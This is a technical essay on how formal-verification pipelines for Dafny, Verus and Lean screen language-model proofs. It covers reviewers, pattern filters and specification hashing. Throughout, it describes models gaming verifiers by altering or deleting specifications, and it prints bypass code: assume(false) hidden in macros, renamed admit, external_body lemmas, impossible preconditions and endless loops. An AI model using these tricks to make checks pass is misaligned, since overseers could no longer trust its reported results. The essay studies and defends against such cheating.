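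The experiment is convincing evidence that some screening is necessary, because it is hard to explain otherwise how the shortcut spread from one program to all of them. The later shortcuts show that banning one string is not enough. The evidence about the individual filters is much weaker. The main comparison removes all three together, and the account of what followed the ban on `assume(false)` gives examples but no counts, so the experiment can't show how much the comparison model adds to the exploit model, or whether either would be enough alone.

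### What the full system produced

With the critique phase, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 programs. The resulting collection, Dafny2Verus, contains 247 translations, 102 records of how a failed program was repaired, and 579 exploits paired with the specifications they satisfy.

The count of 579 exploits does not measure the exploit model's accuracy. The model could find several exploits for one specification, and each Dafny program could produce many specifications. Some of the exploits may also be short, correct solutions to sound specifications. A person would have to review a sample to tell how many rejections were justified.

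The yield of 45% is just as hard to interpret. A program could be missing from the collection either because Verus never accepted a translation of it or because the critique phase discarded every translation Verus accepted. The preprint does not separate these cases, and it reports no false acceptance or false rejection rates for any of the filters.

Tests on new problems do not fill this gap. Llama 3.1 70B solved 27.1% of the HumanEval functions when given examples from the collection, up from 11.8% without them, and adding Treefinement raised the figure to 32.9%. Other people wrote the specifications, so the model could not write a vacuous one. The results show that the examples helped the model write Verus code that verifies, but a mistranslated program can also help in this way if its syntax and proof are sound.

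### A mistranslation in the appendix

The appendix prints three sample translations, and one of them is wrong. The Dafny original defines a function R on the natural numbers:

- R(0) = 0
- R(n) = R(n − 1) − n if R(n − 1) > n
- R(n) = R(n − 1) + n otherwise

A method named `calcR` computes this function with a loop, and its postcondition is `r == R(n)`. The Verus translation has no R. Its postcondition requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Working through the first few values by hand shows where they part:

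| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(n), from the Dafny program | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| n(n + 1)/2, from the Verus translation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 |

At n = 4, the previous value is 6, which is greater than 4, so R subtracts for the first time, while the translation keeps adding.

The two functions disagree for every n greater than 3. R(n) is at most 2n for every n, by induction. The claim is true for n = 0. If R adds at step n, the previous value was at most n, so the new one is at most 2n. If R subtracts, the value gets smaller. But n(n + 1)/2 is greater than 2n whenever n is greater than 3. The translation accepts inputs below 100,000, and on a 64-bit machine its specification requires the wrong answer for 99,996 of them.

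The translated code keeps a loop from 0 to n, like the original, but the loop only counts. After the loop, the code calculates n(n + 1)/2 and returns it. The program contains no bypass, and Verus was right to accept it because the code does exactly what its specification requires.

The translation contained nothing for the string rules to match. The exploit model was also unsuited to this error, because the specification fixes a single result for each n and no constant satisfies it. A short body that computes the formula would satisfy it, so the exploit model might have caused the translation's rejection, but only for the wrong reason. The comparison model was meant to detect the error. It had both programs, and its prompt covered functions used in the specification, but to notice the difference it needed to read R's definition closely or work out a few values. On a quick reading, R is easy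 to mistake for a running sum, since that is what it computes up to n = 3.

Aggarwal and colleagues do not say that this translation passed the critique phase, but they seem to imply it. They cite it as an example immediately after reporting the share of programs that Verus verified and the critique models judged to be aligned, and they later present it as evidence that AlphaVerus can handle complex translations. If it did pass, the comparison model accepted a specification that is wrong almost everywhere, and the people who chose the example also missed the error. One case cannot establish an error rate, but such a mistake is especially surprising in an example chosen to showcase the system.

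A mechanical test would have caught the mistranslation. Each DafnyBench program comes with working code, so running the original for n = 4 gives the correct result, 2. Substituting 2 into the translated postcondition gives 2 = 10, which is false. Since the translated specification rejects a correct answer, the translation must be wrong.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes using this kind of test to check 1,007 translated specifications. A conventional program translated 768 of them, and agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 translated the other 239. The translations were executable, so the researchers could run them on the benchmark's test cases. The test validated 658 specifications, which accepted all the correct cases and rejected all the deliberately altered ones.

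Testing was inconclusive for the other 349, for instance because a specification made a claim about infinitely many values or a suite took too long to finish. An agent compared these with the originals and found no errors, but it read only 20 specifications from a group of 134 and 20 from a group of 44. If 5% of the specifications in the larger group were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in three. However, two thirds of the translations passed a test that did not depend on a model's reading of the code, whereas AlphaVerus has no such result for any of its specifications.

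### Preconditions that prevent overflow

The translation of `calcR` also contains two preconditions that the Dafny original lacks. AlphaVerus permits such additions because a literal translation of a correct Dafny program can fail to verify. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while Rust's ordinary integer types have a fixed size, and Verus requires a proof that no calculation overflows. Limiting the size of the input is often the only way to translate the program without changing its types.

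Aggarwal and colleagues call this a relaxation. It relaxes the demands on the function, which no longer has to handle large inputs, but callers must now prove that their inputs are small enough. If the limit is too low, the specification becomes almost worthless.

The prompts rely on examples to distinguish reasonable limits from unreasonable ones. The repair prompt allows reasonable limits and gives an array length below 10 as an unreasonable one. The comparison prompt uses the Fibonacci numbers, where n ≤ 47 is acceptable and n ≤ 5 is not. The limit is 47 because an unsigned 32-bit integer can hold the 47th Fibonacci number, 2,971,215,073, but not the 48th. With a limit of 5, a program could satisfy the specification by storing six constants.

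Between these extremes, the decision is left to the model. In `calcR`, the two added preconditions require n to be below 100,000 and n(n + 1)/2 to fit in the integer type. A faithful translation would need neither, because R(n) never exceeds 2n and requiring 2n to fit would be enough. The second precondition only makes sense for the wrong formula, so it was a clue to the mistranslation. But the comparison model was instructed to disregard extra preconditions that prevent overflow, which this one appears to do.

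Another sample translation has a milder problem. The original searches part of a list backwards for a value. The translation preserves the postconditions but adds a requirement that the searched part have fewer than 100,000 elements. No calculation in the loop version needs this limit. The code would work equally well on a longer list, but a caller could not rely on it to do so.

This sort of excess is easy to test for by deleting the added precondition. If Verus still accepts the program, the proof did not need it. A failure is less informative. Deleting the second precondition from `calcR` might well make verification fail, because the wrong formula can overflow.

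### What later users found in the collection

The strongest outside evidence on the critique phase comes from *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that repairs failed Verus proofs by finding specific values for which the proof fails. Yang, Sun and colleagues reused the critique phase's output, the Dafny2Verus tasks, and found that many had tautological (always true) preconditions and postconditions. They screened the tasks with five votes by a language model and kept 67.

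The exploit model should catch tautological postconditions, so the finding suggests that the critique phase accepted bad specifications of the kind that is easiest to catch. However, 67 divided by the 247 translations is not a reliable measure of the phase's success rate, because the votes came from a language model, which can make mistakes, and the tasks may not correspond one to one with the original translations.

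Some of the tautologies may also have come from the Dafny programs. *A benchmark for vericoding*, which used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, reports a similar problem. Manual inspection of a random sample of the translations found a handful that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost part of their meaning in translation, while others were faithful copies of incomplete specifications written by people. If the source specification is vacuous, even a perfect comparison model will approve a faithful translation of it, so only the exploit model can catch the problem.

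A vacuous specification does more harm in a benchmark than in a prompt. In a prompt, it can still show the model correct Verus syntax, but in a benchmark it gives credit to programs that do nothing useful. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), a team that includes all three creators of AlphaVerus, used the collection for both training and testing in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. Their version has 274 problems adapted from the AlphaVerus pipeline. One model proposes new specifications, and a second model, with 3 billion parameters, learns to write programs that satisfy them. After training on the collection's specifications and new ones derived from them, the second model solved 65.6% of the 274 problems on its first attempt, compared with 24.1% for the AlphaVerus method. Any tautological problems in the set would raise both scores. They could also widen the gap if training mainly taught the model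 to write code that compiles.

The training loop has some protection against vacuous specifications. It classifies each problem by how often the second model solves it, so a vacuous one would normally count as easy. The loop also prompts the first model for harder problems. But it has no equivalent of the exploit or comparison model. After removing duplicates, Wilf and colleagues use a form of Verus that ignores the function's body to check that each new specification has valid preconditions and postconditions. The postcondition `result == result` passes this check.

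## How does AxDafny's reviewer system decide whether to accept a program?

In AxDafny, the specification comes with the task, and the model writes only the code and the proof. The reviewer runs Dafny and has to make sure that the model has not changed the specification or used a proof bypass. AlphaVerus, by contrast, has to compare specifications across two languages because its model writes a new specification for each translation.

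Breen and colleagues built AxDafny at Axiomatic AI and released it in June 2026. They also presented it at ICML under the name *DafnyProver*. Its design comes from AxProverBase, an agent for proving theorems in Lean that Requena, Letson and colleagues described in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). That paper includes the agent's prompts and a complete run, which show in detail how a reviewer of this kind works.

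### Proposer, reviewer and memory

AxDafny is a loop with three parts. The proposer is a language model that writes a Dafny file with code, loop invariants, assertions and arguments that each loop in the code terminates. The reviewer either accepts the file, which ends the AxDafny loop, or returns an explanation of what is wrong with it. The memory carries information about failed attempts into the next one. If the reviewer never accepts a file, AxDafny stops when the budget runs out.

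Memory strongly affects how well such a loop works. The simplest version of AxProverBase showed the proposer only its latest failed attempt, and the proposer kept returning to the same mistakes every few rounds. Requena and colleagues got better results by having the model keep short notes and revise them after each failure. The agent proved 7% more theorems on average with these notes than with the last five attempts shown in full, at 20% lower total cost.

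### The four checks

AxDafny's reviewer applies four checks in order:

1. Every `requires` and `ensures` clause from the original file must still be present.
2. The file must not contain `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` or `{:extern}`.
3. The command `dafny verify` must accept the file.
4. A language model looks for tricks that the earlier checks missed.

The attribute `{:axiom}` makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. `{:extern}` marks code written in another language, which Dafny cannot check, so Dafny assumes the code satisfies its contract.

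This order saves time and money. The first two checks only examine the file's text, while verification can take minutes and a call to a language model costs money. The system therefore calls the model only on files that Dafny has already verified.

The clause check would reject the first spoiled version of `Max` from the opening section, because an always-true postcondition replaced the two original ones. The pattern filter would reject the third version, which contained `assume false`. This filter is broader than AlphaVerus's search for `assume(false)` because it bans every `assume`.

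The second version kept both original postconditions but added a precondition that no input could meet. Only the language model could reject it. It would pass the first three checks because nothing is missing from the specification, the file contains no banned construct, and Dafny can verify it.

The language model is also responsible for changes to definitions. Suppose a sorting task includes this predicate and a method whose result r must satisfy it:

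```
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>)
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(r)
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The second postcondition requires r to contain the same elements as s, each the same number of times. If the proposer replaces the body of `Sorted` with `true`, the text of both `ensures` clauses stays the same, but a method that returns its input unchanged now verifies. The clause check cannot detect this because the change is in the predicate.

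Anyone who compares the two files can easily spot a predicate rewritten to `true`, but they might miss a smaller change. If `|s| - 1` replaces `|s|`, the predicate no longer covers the last element, so a program could sort everything else and leave the last element where it was. The altered condition looks ordinary, and off-by-one differences are common in correct code.

A mechanical check for changed definitions would work better than a model's judgment. The reviewer could copy the original definitions back into the candidate file and run Dafny again. If the proof depended on a weaker version of `Sorted`, it would fail. LCB-Pro-Dafny, the benchmark that Breen and colleagues built alongside AxDafny, does not allow submissions to change the supplied definitions, so restoring them could not harm a program that follows the rules.

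### What the Lean reviewer has to answer

In AxProverBase, the language model receives the original theorem and the proposed proof. It checks whether the theorem's statement is unchanged, whether the proof is free of `sorry` and `admit`, and whether it is free of other problems, such as undefined names, syntax errors or faulty logic. The model is supposed to approve the proof only if it passes all three checks.

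Most of the model's review repeats earlier checks, because the model sees a proof only after Lean has compiled it and a separate check has found no `sorry`. A proof with a syntax error or an undefined name would already have failed to compile, although one of the prompt's three worked examples shows the model rejecting a proof for an undefined name. Asking the model whether the theorem statement has been changed is more useful, because Lean will compile a proof of an altered theorem. But a program could check this by comparing the text of the two statements.

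The reviewer's prompt also includes an open-ended request to look for other problems. Requena and colleagues use fixed rules to check for known loopholes and the language model as an extra safeguard. They mention `apply?`, a Lean command that searches for a useful theorem and can leave a proof that compiles but is incomplete. The reviewer's prompt does not mention that command or new axioms, so the model has to recognize such tricks on its own.

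The prompt could also cause false rejections. A model that misunderstands one step of a long proof may report a logical error in a proof that Lean has correctly accepted. All three worked examples end in rejection, including the one labelled as typical, which may make the model more likely to object. In a loop, a single false rejection does little harm because the proposer can try again, but if the model keeps making the same objection, a correct proof could use up the whole budget.

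AxDafny's language model has more to examine than its Lean counterpart because a Dafny file may contain many definitions and helper methods. The predicate example shows why some comparison of meaning is necessary, but not how reliably a model makes it.

### How a rejected file returns to the proposer

The version of `Max` that counts upwards in a loop can illustrate the process. Suppose the proposer writes the loop but gives it only one invariant:

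```
  c := a;
  while c < b
    invariant a <= c
  {
    c := c + 1;
  }
```

The file contains the original clauses and no bypass, so it goes to Dafny. Dafny can prove that, after the loop, c is at least a and at least b, but not that c equals one of them. The reviewer returns the verification error, which identifies the postcondition that Dafny could not prove. The error goes into the memory along with the failed code.

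The proposer could now cheat by adding `assume c == a || c == b;` after the loop, which would make Dafny accept the file. But the pattern filter would reject the file before Dafny ran and return its own feedback to the proposer. If the proposer instead adds the missing invariant, `c == a || c <= b`, Dafny can complete the proof. The language model then compares the new file with the original, and if it finds nothing wrong, the revision loop ends.

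Requena and colleagues reproduce a real run of the same kind. The agent had to prove that if two elements a and b of a ring satisfy ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². A ring is a structure with addition and multiplication in which ab need not equal ba. The agent's first proof used Lean's `ring` command, which assumes that ab = ba, and the build failed with errors in three places.

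The memory model recorded that `ring` was unsuitable, that the proposer would have to expand the squares by hand, and that one step of the failed proof, ab + ba = 0, was correct and worth keeping. The second attempt followed this approach and compiled. The reviewer then restated both versions of the theorem, found them identical, found no `sorry`, and approved the proof.

In that run, every rejection came from the compiler. The example shows how feedback helps an honest proposer repair a proof, but it gives no evidence that the language model can catch a dishonest proposer.

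The two systems also treat unfinished proofs differently. AxProverBase encourages the proposer to leave a `sorry` where it is stuck, and the compiler stage reports what remains to be proved there. A Dafny programmer can use a temporary `assume` in a similar way, but AxDafny's pattern filter rejects any file containing one before it reaches the verifier. Banning every `assume` is safer than trying to judge which ones are temporary, but it takes away a legitimate debugging tool.

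### Why keeping every clause is not enough

The clause check has a flaw in the way it treats preconditions. Let R and E be the sets of `requires` and `ensures` clauses in the original file, and R′ and E′ the sets in the new one. The check requires

R ⊆ R′ and E ⊆ E′

The proposer may add clauses but not remove them. This rule is right for postconditions, because an extra guarantee leaves the caller's existing ones intact. It should be reversed for preconditions, because each one added reduces the set of inputs the method has to handle.

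| Change to the specification | Effect on the method's contract | Result of the clause check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a postcondition | Guarantees at least as much | Pass |
| Remove a postcondition | May guarantee less | Fail |
| Add a precondition | May cover fewer inputs | Pass |
| Remove a precondition | Covers at least as many inputs | Fail |

The check therefore allows a harmful change to the preconditions and prohibits a harmless one. An impossible precondition is the extreme case, but a milder one can also make the task trivial. If the proposer adds `requires a >= b` to `Max`, the method can return `a`. For the sorting task, `requires |s| <= 1` limits the input to lists with at most one element, which are already sorted.

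A safe rule would be

R′ ⊆ R and E ⊆ E′

Requiring the preconditions to match exactly would be simpler still, which is why Tan's anti-cheating check compared the clauses with the originals. LCB-Pro-Dafny forbids submissions from weakening the supplied specification, so adding a precondition breaks the benchmark's rules. The subset check alone cannot enforce that rule, so the language model has to enforce it.

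One reason to allow extra clauses is that legitimate proofs often need helper lemmas, which add their own preconditions and postconditions to the file. But the checker must then match each original clause to its method. If it only checks that each clause appears somewhere in the file, the proposer could move a postcondition from `Max` to a dummy method that nothing calls. The dummy could have the precondition `false`, which would make its body trivial to verify.

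A textual comparison can also reject a harmless edit. For example, splitting `ensures c >= a && c >= b` into two clauses preserves its meaning but removes the original clause from the file. This kind of false rejection uses up one of the proposer's attempts, but it is easy to fix once the reviewer reports it.

The clause check also does not protect the executable code. That is fine for LCB-Pro-Dafny, where writing the code is part of the task, but in DafnyBench the code is given and the model only has to restore the missing proof hints. A proposer could make the proof easier by replacing a complicated loop with a simpler one that meets the same specification. If the specification is weak, the new code might not compute the same result. Removing the hints from both files and comparing what is left would detect the replacement.

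### Verification rates on two benchmarks

DafnyBench tests whether a model can write proof hints for existing programs. According to its README, the collection has a complete version of each program and one with the hints removed. The model fills in the missing hints, and Dafny checks the result. Dafny's verdict alone would not be a safe test, so a meaningful score also depends on checks like the first two in AxDafny's reviewer.

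AxDafny verified 725 of the 782 programs in *DafnyBench* (92.7%), about six percentage points more than the best earlier system. When Loughridge and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the best result was 68%.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed the programs that need no hints from their own experiments, which left 562 of the benchmark's 782. The other 220 verify as supplied, so a system that returned every program unchanged would score 28%. If AxDafny passed all 220, it solved 505 of the 562 that need hints, or about 90%.

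LCB-Pro-Dafny is a harder test because the model has to write the algorithm as well as the proof. Breen and colleagues made it by translating 250 competition programming problems from the LiveCodeBench-Pro benchmark into Dafny tasks with formal specifications. There are 100 easy tasks, 100 medium and 50 hard. AxDafny verified 141 tasks (56.4%), while a single attempt by GPT-5.5 verified 29 (11.6%).

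The comparison sets a loop of repeated attempts against a single attempt without feedback, so it shows the value of the whole system. Work on AxProverBase gives some indication of where the gain comes from. On 100 university-level competition problems, Requena and colleagues found that sampling many independent proofs helped only a little. Showing the model its errors and letting it revise the proof helped most, followed by memory and then by tools for searching Lean's mathematical library.

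Neither project measured what the reviewer contributes. The AxDafny paper has no experiment without the reviewer and does not report how many files each check rejected. The AxProverBase experiments vary the feedback, memory, tools, language model and amount of reasoning, but always keep the reviewer. An analysis of the agent's errors sorts failures by the first error in the build output, so it does not count proofs that compiled but that the reviewer then rejected.

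A high verification rate doesn't show that the reviewer works, because rejecting a file that Dafny would have accepted turns an apparent success into a failure, at least until the proposer finds a better solution. A reviewer that missed every invalid solution could therefore produce a higher rate than one that caught them all. Without rejection counts and a manual check of some accepted files, nobody can tell whether the proposer rarely produced invalid solutions, the reviewer caught them, or some of the 725 and 141 successes are invalid.

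On the 100 easy tasks, AxDafny's loop verified 86 with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, 77 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75 with GPT-5.5 at low effort and 52 with Claude Opus 4.5. These differences probably reflect how well each model writes Dafny, but if the same model both wrote and reviewed the programs, a lenient reviewer could also have raised a score. The proposer can also revise a trick after each rejection, so it has several chances to find one that the reviewer misses.

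### Screening the benchmark's specifications

Even a perfect reviewer would protect only the specification it was given, even if it was weak. Breen and colleagues drafted the specifications for LCB-Pro-Dafny with help from language models, then reviewed them by hand. They revised or removed tasks whose specifications were inconsistent, incomplete or vacuous.

All 250 specifications also passed several automatic checks. They had no syntax or type errors in Dafny, each had an `ensures` clause, and none had a trivially true postcondition. These checks rule out the most obvious vacuous specifications, but they provide little evidence that the remaining clauses describe the right result.

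Breen and colleagues had a language model compare each specification with the original problem. It flagged 14 of the 250, or 5.6%, as mismatches that needed fixing. In one medium task, the answer was a set of objects, but the specification represented it as a sequence and allowed the same object to appear twice. The researchers required the sequence's entries to be distinct, and they revised and reviewed the other flagged specifications too.

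This kind of omission can change the problem. Suppose the task is to choose objects whose weights add up to 10, and the only objects weigh 5 and 3. There is no valid choice, but a sequence that lists the first object twice would satisfy the specification.

We cannot infer how many errors remain from the 14 correct detections, because Breen and colleagues do not report what share of real mismatches the model finds. If it finds 70%, about six would remain undiscovered, and if it finds only half, another 14 would. Estimating this share would require people to check a sample of the specifications that the model did not flag.

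The last check looked for vacuous specifications by trying to satisfy them with useless programs. No placeholder implementation verified. Neither did any of the generated programs that returned a constant or an empty result, though this second test applied to only 234 of the 250 tasks.

This check is similar in purpose to AlphaVerus's exploit model, but it uses a fixed set of programs instead of asking a model to invent them. Its results are therefore easy to reproduce and don't depend on a model's skill, but it covers a narrower range of exploits. It probably would not have caught the missing rule about duplicate objects, because no single constant gives the right total for every input.

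A useless program can also fail verification even when it satisfies the specification, because Dafny may not find the proof. This is more likely when the specification uses complicated statements about every element of a collection. Dafny's solver needs patterns, called triggers, to decide when to apply such a statement. Under Dafny's stricter default settings, 49 of the 250 specifications produced warnings about triggers. For those tasks, a failed proof is weaker evidence that the specification excludes the useless program. Testing a specification on known wrong outputs would make the check less dependent on the solver.

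The screening is good evidence that few of the 250 specifications are completely vacuous, but much weaker evidence that few are missing one condition. The model's review did find at least one such omission.

### Running the verified programs

Breen and colleagues could also check the results against LiveCodeBench-Pro's own tests, which do not depend on the Dafny specifications. A verified program that gives a wrong answer on one of these tests would reveal a fault somewhere, most likely in the specification or the reviewer.

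The researchers took 127 verified programs from the easy and medium tasks, compiled them to Python, and ran them under the original time limits. Of these, 38 passed and 89 exceeded a time or memory limit. The researchers report no wrong answers.

The 38 successes are the best evidence that AxDafny's accepted programs can solve the intended problems, but they are not enough to estimate an error rate for all 127. Even if the 38 were a random sample, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 8%. But they are the programs that ran quickly enough to finish, so programs for simpler problems are probably overrepresented.

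The other 89 do not show whether the programs are correct, because a program that runs out of time gives no final answer to compare with the expected one. It would help to know how many tests each program completed before reaching the limit, since there is more evidence that a program is correct if it answered 20 small cases correctly than if it stopped on the first.

So many programs could be slow for innocent reasons. Dafny's postconditions describe the result and don't limit the running time, so the proposer can satisfy them with a slow algorithm that is easier to prove than a fast one. Suppose a task asks how many pairs in a list of 200,000 numbers add up to zero. Checking every pair is the easiest method to verify, but it takes about 20 billion steps, or over half an hour at ten million steps per second. Competition time limits also tend to assume a fast compiled language such as C++,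 and Python is much slower.

AxDafny's 56.4% is not comparable with scores on the original benchmark. GPT-5.2's score of 53.1% there, at high reasoning effort, counts only programs that passed the tests within the time limits. The 38 AxDafny programs that passed amount to 19% of the 200 easy and medium tasks.

The timeouts are evidence against some kinds of cheating. A program that returned a constant would usually finish almost at once and give a wrong answer. So would many programs that rely on an added precondition, because Dafny does not check preconditions when the compiled program runs. A version of `Max` that required a to be at least b would still run on 3 and 5 and wrongly return 3. No wrong answers were reported in 127 programs, so such tricks were probably rare on the easy and medium tasks.

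A program that never finishes would look the same as a slow one, however. Infinite loops were among the shortcuts that appeared in AlphaVerus, and Dafny allows them if the author adds the clause `decreases *`:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
  decreases *
{
  c := 0;
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The method never returns, so Dafny accepts it. Both original `ensures` clauses are present, and `decreases *` is not among the four constructs the pattern filter bans. As with an added precondition, only the language model could reject the program.

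There is no sign that AxDafny's proposer used this trick, and slow algorithms more likely explain the 89 timeouts. A text search for `decreases *` would show whether it did. To check whether the remaining programs are correct, the researchers could run them on smaller inputs or compile them to a faster language and allow more time.

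## How are unproved assumptions caught in Dafny and Verus?

The string rules in AlphaVerus and the pattern filter in AxDafny both search a program's text for known bypasses. This search is fast, but it can miss bypasses because the model can write them in many ways. A stronger check parses the program into a tree of functions, clauses and statements, and compares the tree with the original task. Some proofs contain no bypass but are still vacuous because their assumptions contradict one another. Dafny can detect some of these by examining which facts the solver used.

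### How a bypass hides from a text search

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, translate designs from TLA+, a language for modelling distributed systems, into Verus and have a language model prove properties of them. Their appendix prints examples of bypasses that their checks reject. One hides `assume(false)` in a macro, a named piece of code that Rust copies in wherever the name appears:

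```
macro_rules! m { () => { assume(false) } }
proof { m!(); }
```

The proof itself contains only `m!()`. A search of the whole file for `assume(false)` would still find the macro's definition. But if the macro took its argument from the call, `assume` would be in the definition and `false` in the call, so the search would find nothing.

Another example imports `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, under the name `shh`. The proof then calls `shh()`, so a search for `admit()` fails. A third uses no word for assuming anything:

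```
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn any_fact() ensures false {}
```

The attribute `external_body` makes Verus trust a function's postcondition without checking its body. For example, a function `any_fact()` could have this attribute, an empty body and the postcondition `false`. A call to it looks like an ordinary use of a lemma, but it gives the calling proof `false` as a fact, and everything else follows from that.

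Searching for single words such as `admit` and `external_body` would catch all three examples, provided the list is complete. It would also reject legitimate programs that use those words in a comment or a variable name, or whose task already included them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, for instance, the unfinished Verus tasks contain `assume(false)` as a placeholder for the missing code.

A text search can also match clauses that have been commented out. The vericoding researchers worried that a model might open a comment in one part of its answer and close it in a later part, so that Verus would ignore the specification in between. They report that no model tried this.

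### One check for the task, another for the proof

Strelbytska and colleagues use two deterministic checks, meaning that the same files always get the same verdict. The first uses lynette, a tool from the earlier proof-writing system AutoVerus, to make sure the model has not changed the task. It parses the original file and the model's file, sets aside the proof annotations, and requires the following to be identical:

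- function signatures
- preconditions and postconditions
- the bodies of functions used in specifications
- executable code

The model may add proofs and specification functions, but it may not delete anything. Rewriting the predicate `Sorted` to `true`, as in the previous section, would fail because lynette compares the predicate's body as well as the clause that uses it. Because lynette also compares the executable code with the original, it is suitable only for tasks that supply the code.

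lynette deliberately ignores what is inside a proof, since a lemma can have many valid proofs and the agent should be free to choose. The block `proof { admit(); }` therefore passes. So does `any_fact`, which is just a new proof function. A file that passes lynette addresses the original problem, but its proof may be fake.

The second check covers this gap. It rejects any construct that introduces trust, such as `assume` or `external_body`, if it appears in the model's file but not in the task, ignoring comments. Strelbytska and colleagues call such constructs "net-new". Because the check compares the file with the task, the supplied files can keep assumptions about hardware or libraries. But the comparison needs to cover the number and position of these constructs, or a model could add an `assume` to any file that already had one.

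Autonomous agents often run with administrator rights, which can let them skip checks. The TLA-Verus pipeline therefore gives the proving agent, the reviewing model and a set of control scripts separate user accounts. Only the scripts can add a proof to the main version of the project, and only after both checks and the reviewing model have accepted it. The scripts also record each verdict in a signed log that the proving agent can read but not alter.

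When comparing models, the researchers used a simpler safeguard. Each model returned only the body of one proof, which a program inserted into the original file. This makes it much harder for a model to change the specification, but the proof still needs the second check.

### Comparing specifications by hash

VeruSyn, the system in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, generates verified Rust programs as training data. Its developers found that small models were especially prone to cheating, and that without a filter the models they trained cheated more and more. The models cheated most often by changing the specification.

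In one case, a model had to prove that a set containing exactly the numbers below some bound is finite and has the expected size. It deleted the keyword `ensures`. In Verus, conditions are listed after their keyword, so the two postconditions became part of the list of preconditions above them, and the lemma assumed what it was supposed to prove. Searching for the text of each condition would not have revealed the change, because all the conditions were still there.

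VeruSyn catches this by comparing the parsed specifications:

1. Parse the input program and the model's output.
2. Look up each input function by name in the output, and reject the output if one is missing.
3. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each function's specification in both programs, and reject the output if any pair differs.

The hash H works upwards from the leaves of the syntax tree, which are individual names, numbers and symbols:

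H(leaf) = md5(text of the leaf)

H(node) = md5(type of the node) | H(child₁) | … | H(childₖ)

MD5 is a standard function that turns text of any length into 128 bits. The pseudocode does not define the symbol |, which could mean joining the hashes end to end or combining them with a bitwise OR. Only joining makes sense here, because OR ignores order and would give `a <= b` the same hash as `b <= a`.

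Unlike a comparison of raw text, this method ignores line breaks and spacing. But like AxDafny's clause check, it would reject a harmless split of one postcondition into two. It may also be less strict than lynette about definitions. If the model weakens `Sorted`, the clause `ensures Sorted(r)` keeps the same hash, so the method would miss the change unless the program treats a predicate's body as part of its specification.

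VeruSyn then finds every use of `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` and `axiom` in both programs and rejects the output if the model has added any. Unlike the others, `assert(false)` is something Verus has to prove, which it can do only where the assumptions contradict each other. A proof by contradiction normally ends with `assert(false)`, so this rule will reject some legitimate proofs.

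One printed cheat, the endless loop already seen in AlphaVerus, passes both comparisons. Here it is written as `loop { assert(true); }` just before the end of a function. Verus's developers have since closed this loophole by requiring every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which shows that the loop will end.

The VeruSyn paper describes these cheats but doesn't count them. The closest figure is the drop in verified programs, from 7.7 million to 6.9 million, after the move to a newer version of Verus that enforced the loop rule. Some of the 800,000 lost programs may have depended on endless loops, but the new version changed other things too, so others may have been legitimate programs that the language model updating them could not repair.

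### Screening in the vericoding benchmark

In the vericoding benchmark, the model fills marked gaps in a file. A program first checks the model's text for bypass patterns, then inserts it into the original template and runs Dafny, Verus or Lean. A submission succeeds only if it passes both the pattern check and the verifier. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts for most tasks and ten for a set of harder ones on large-number arithmetic.

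The template keeps the model from replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`. But the model can define new lemmas in the gaps for helper functions, and it could declare one as an axiom. The prompts forbid this, and the pattern check is supposed to enforce the ban. *A benchmark for vericoding* describes cheating strategies that the researchers saw during their experiments, but it does not report how many submissions the check rejected.

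The researchers also inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, or about 120 programs. They found no cheating that the automatic checks had missed. Finding none in a random sample of 120 is compatible with a true rate of missed cheating of up to roughly 2.5%.

The specifications were a bigger problem. About 9% of those inspected were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so nearly a quarter of the successes solved the wrong task. These shares may be lower across the whole benchmark, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and will be overrepresented among successes. Even so, screening for bypasses addresses only part of the problem.

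### Contradictions with no forbidden word

The impossible precondition `a < b && b < a` from the first section makes a proof vacuous without any bypass. If the specification given to the model already contains it, every check described so far will accept the proof, because the model has neither changed the specification nor added an assumption.

Strelbytska and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind in a public TLA+ specification modelled on Raft, a protocol that computers use to elect a leader. A language model had to prove that two computers could never be leaders in the same election term. It instead described a ten-step sequence of events that supposedly violated this property. A second model, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible because the specification required one set of messages to equal two different sets at once.

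The first model then proved the property, but the proof relied on a similar contradiction elsewhere in the specification. In any cluster of two or more computers, no computer could become a candidate, so there would never be an election and therefore never two leaders. The proof was valid and contained no bypass, and a language model found the problem only by reading the specification.

Contradictory axioms are more dangerous than a contradictory precondition, because every proof that uses the axioms can rely on the contradiction. In *miniF2F-Dafny*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and Bouissou (2025) translated 488 mathematics problems into Dafny. Dafny has no built-in logarithm, so they declared one with `{:axiom}`. In the paper's version, log(x) is positive exactly when x is greater than 1, negative exactly when x is between 0 and 1, and zero exactly when x is 1.

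These rules are right for positive x, but the declaration has no precondition that excludes other values. If x is −1, the rules imply that the result is not positive, negative or zero, which is impossible for a real number. A proof could therefore mention `log(-1.0)` and derive `false`. Adding the precondition `x > 0.0` would fix this. There is no evidence that a model exploited the mistake, but a ban on new axioms would not have prevented it.

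The same danger arises when Dafny code calls a library in another language. *Cautionary Tales*, a page on Dafny's wiki, warns that programmers can easily write contradictory specifications for C# classes by accident, and that Dafny will use the contradiction whenever the program calls an affected method.

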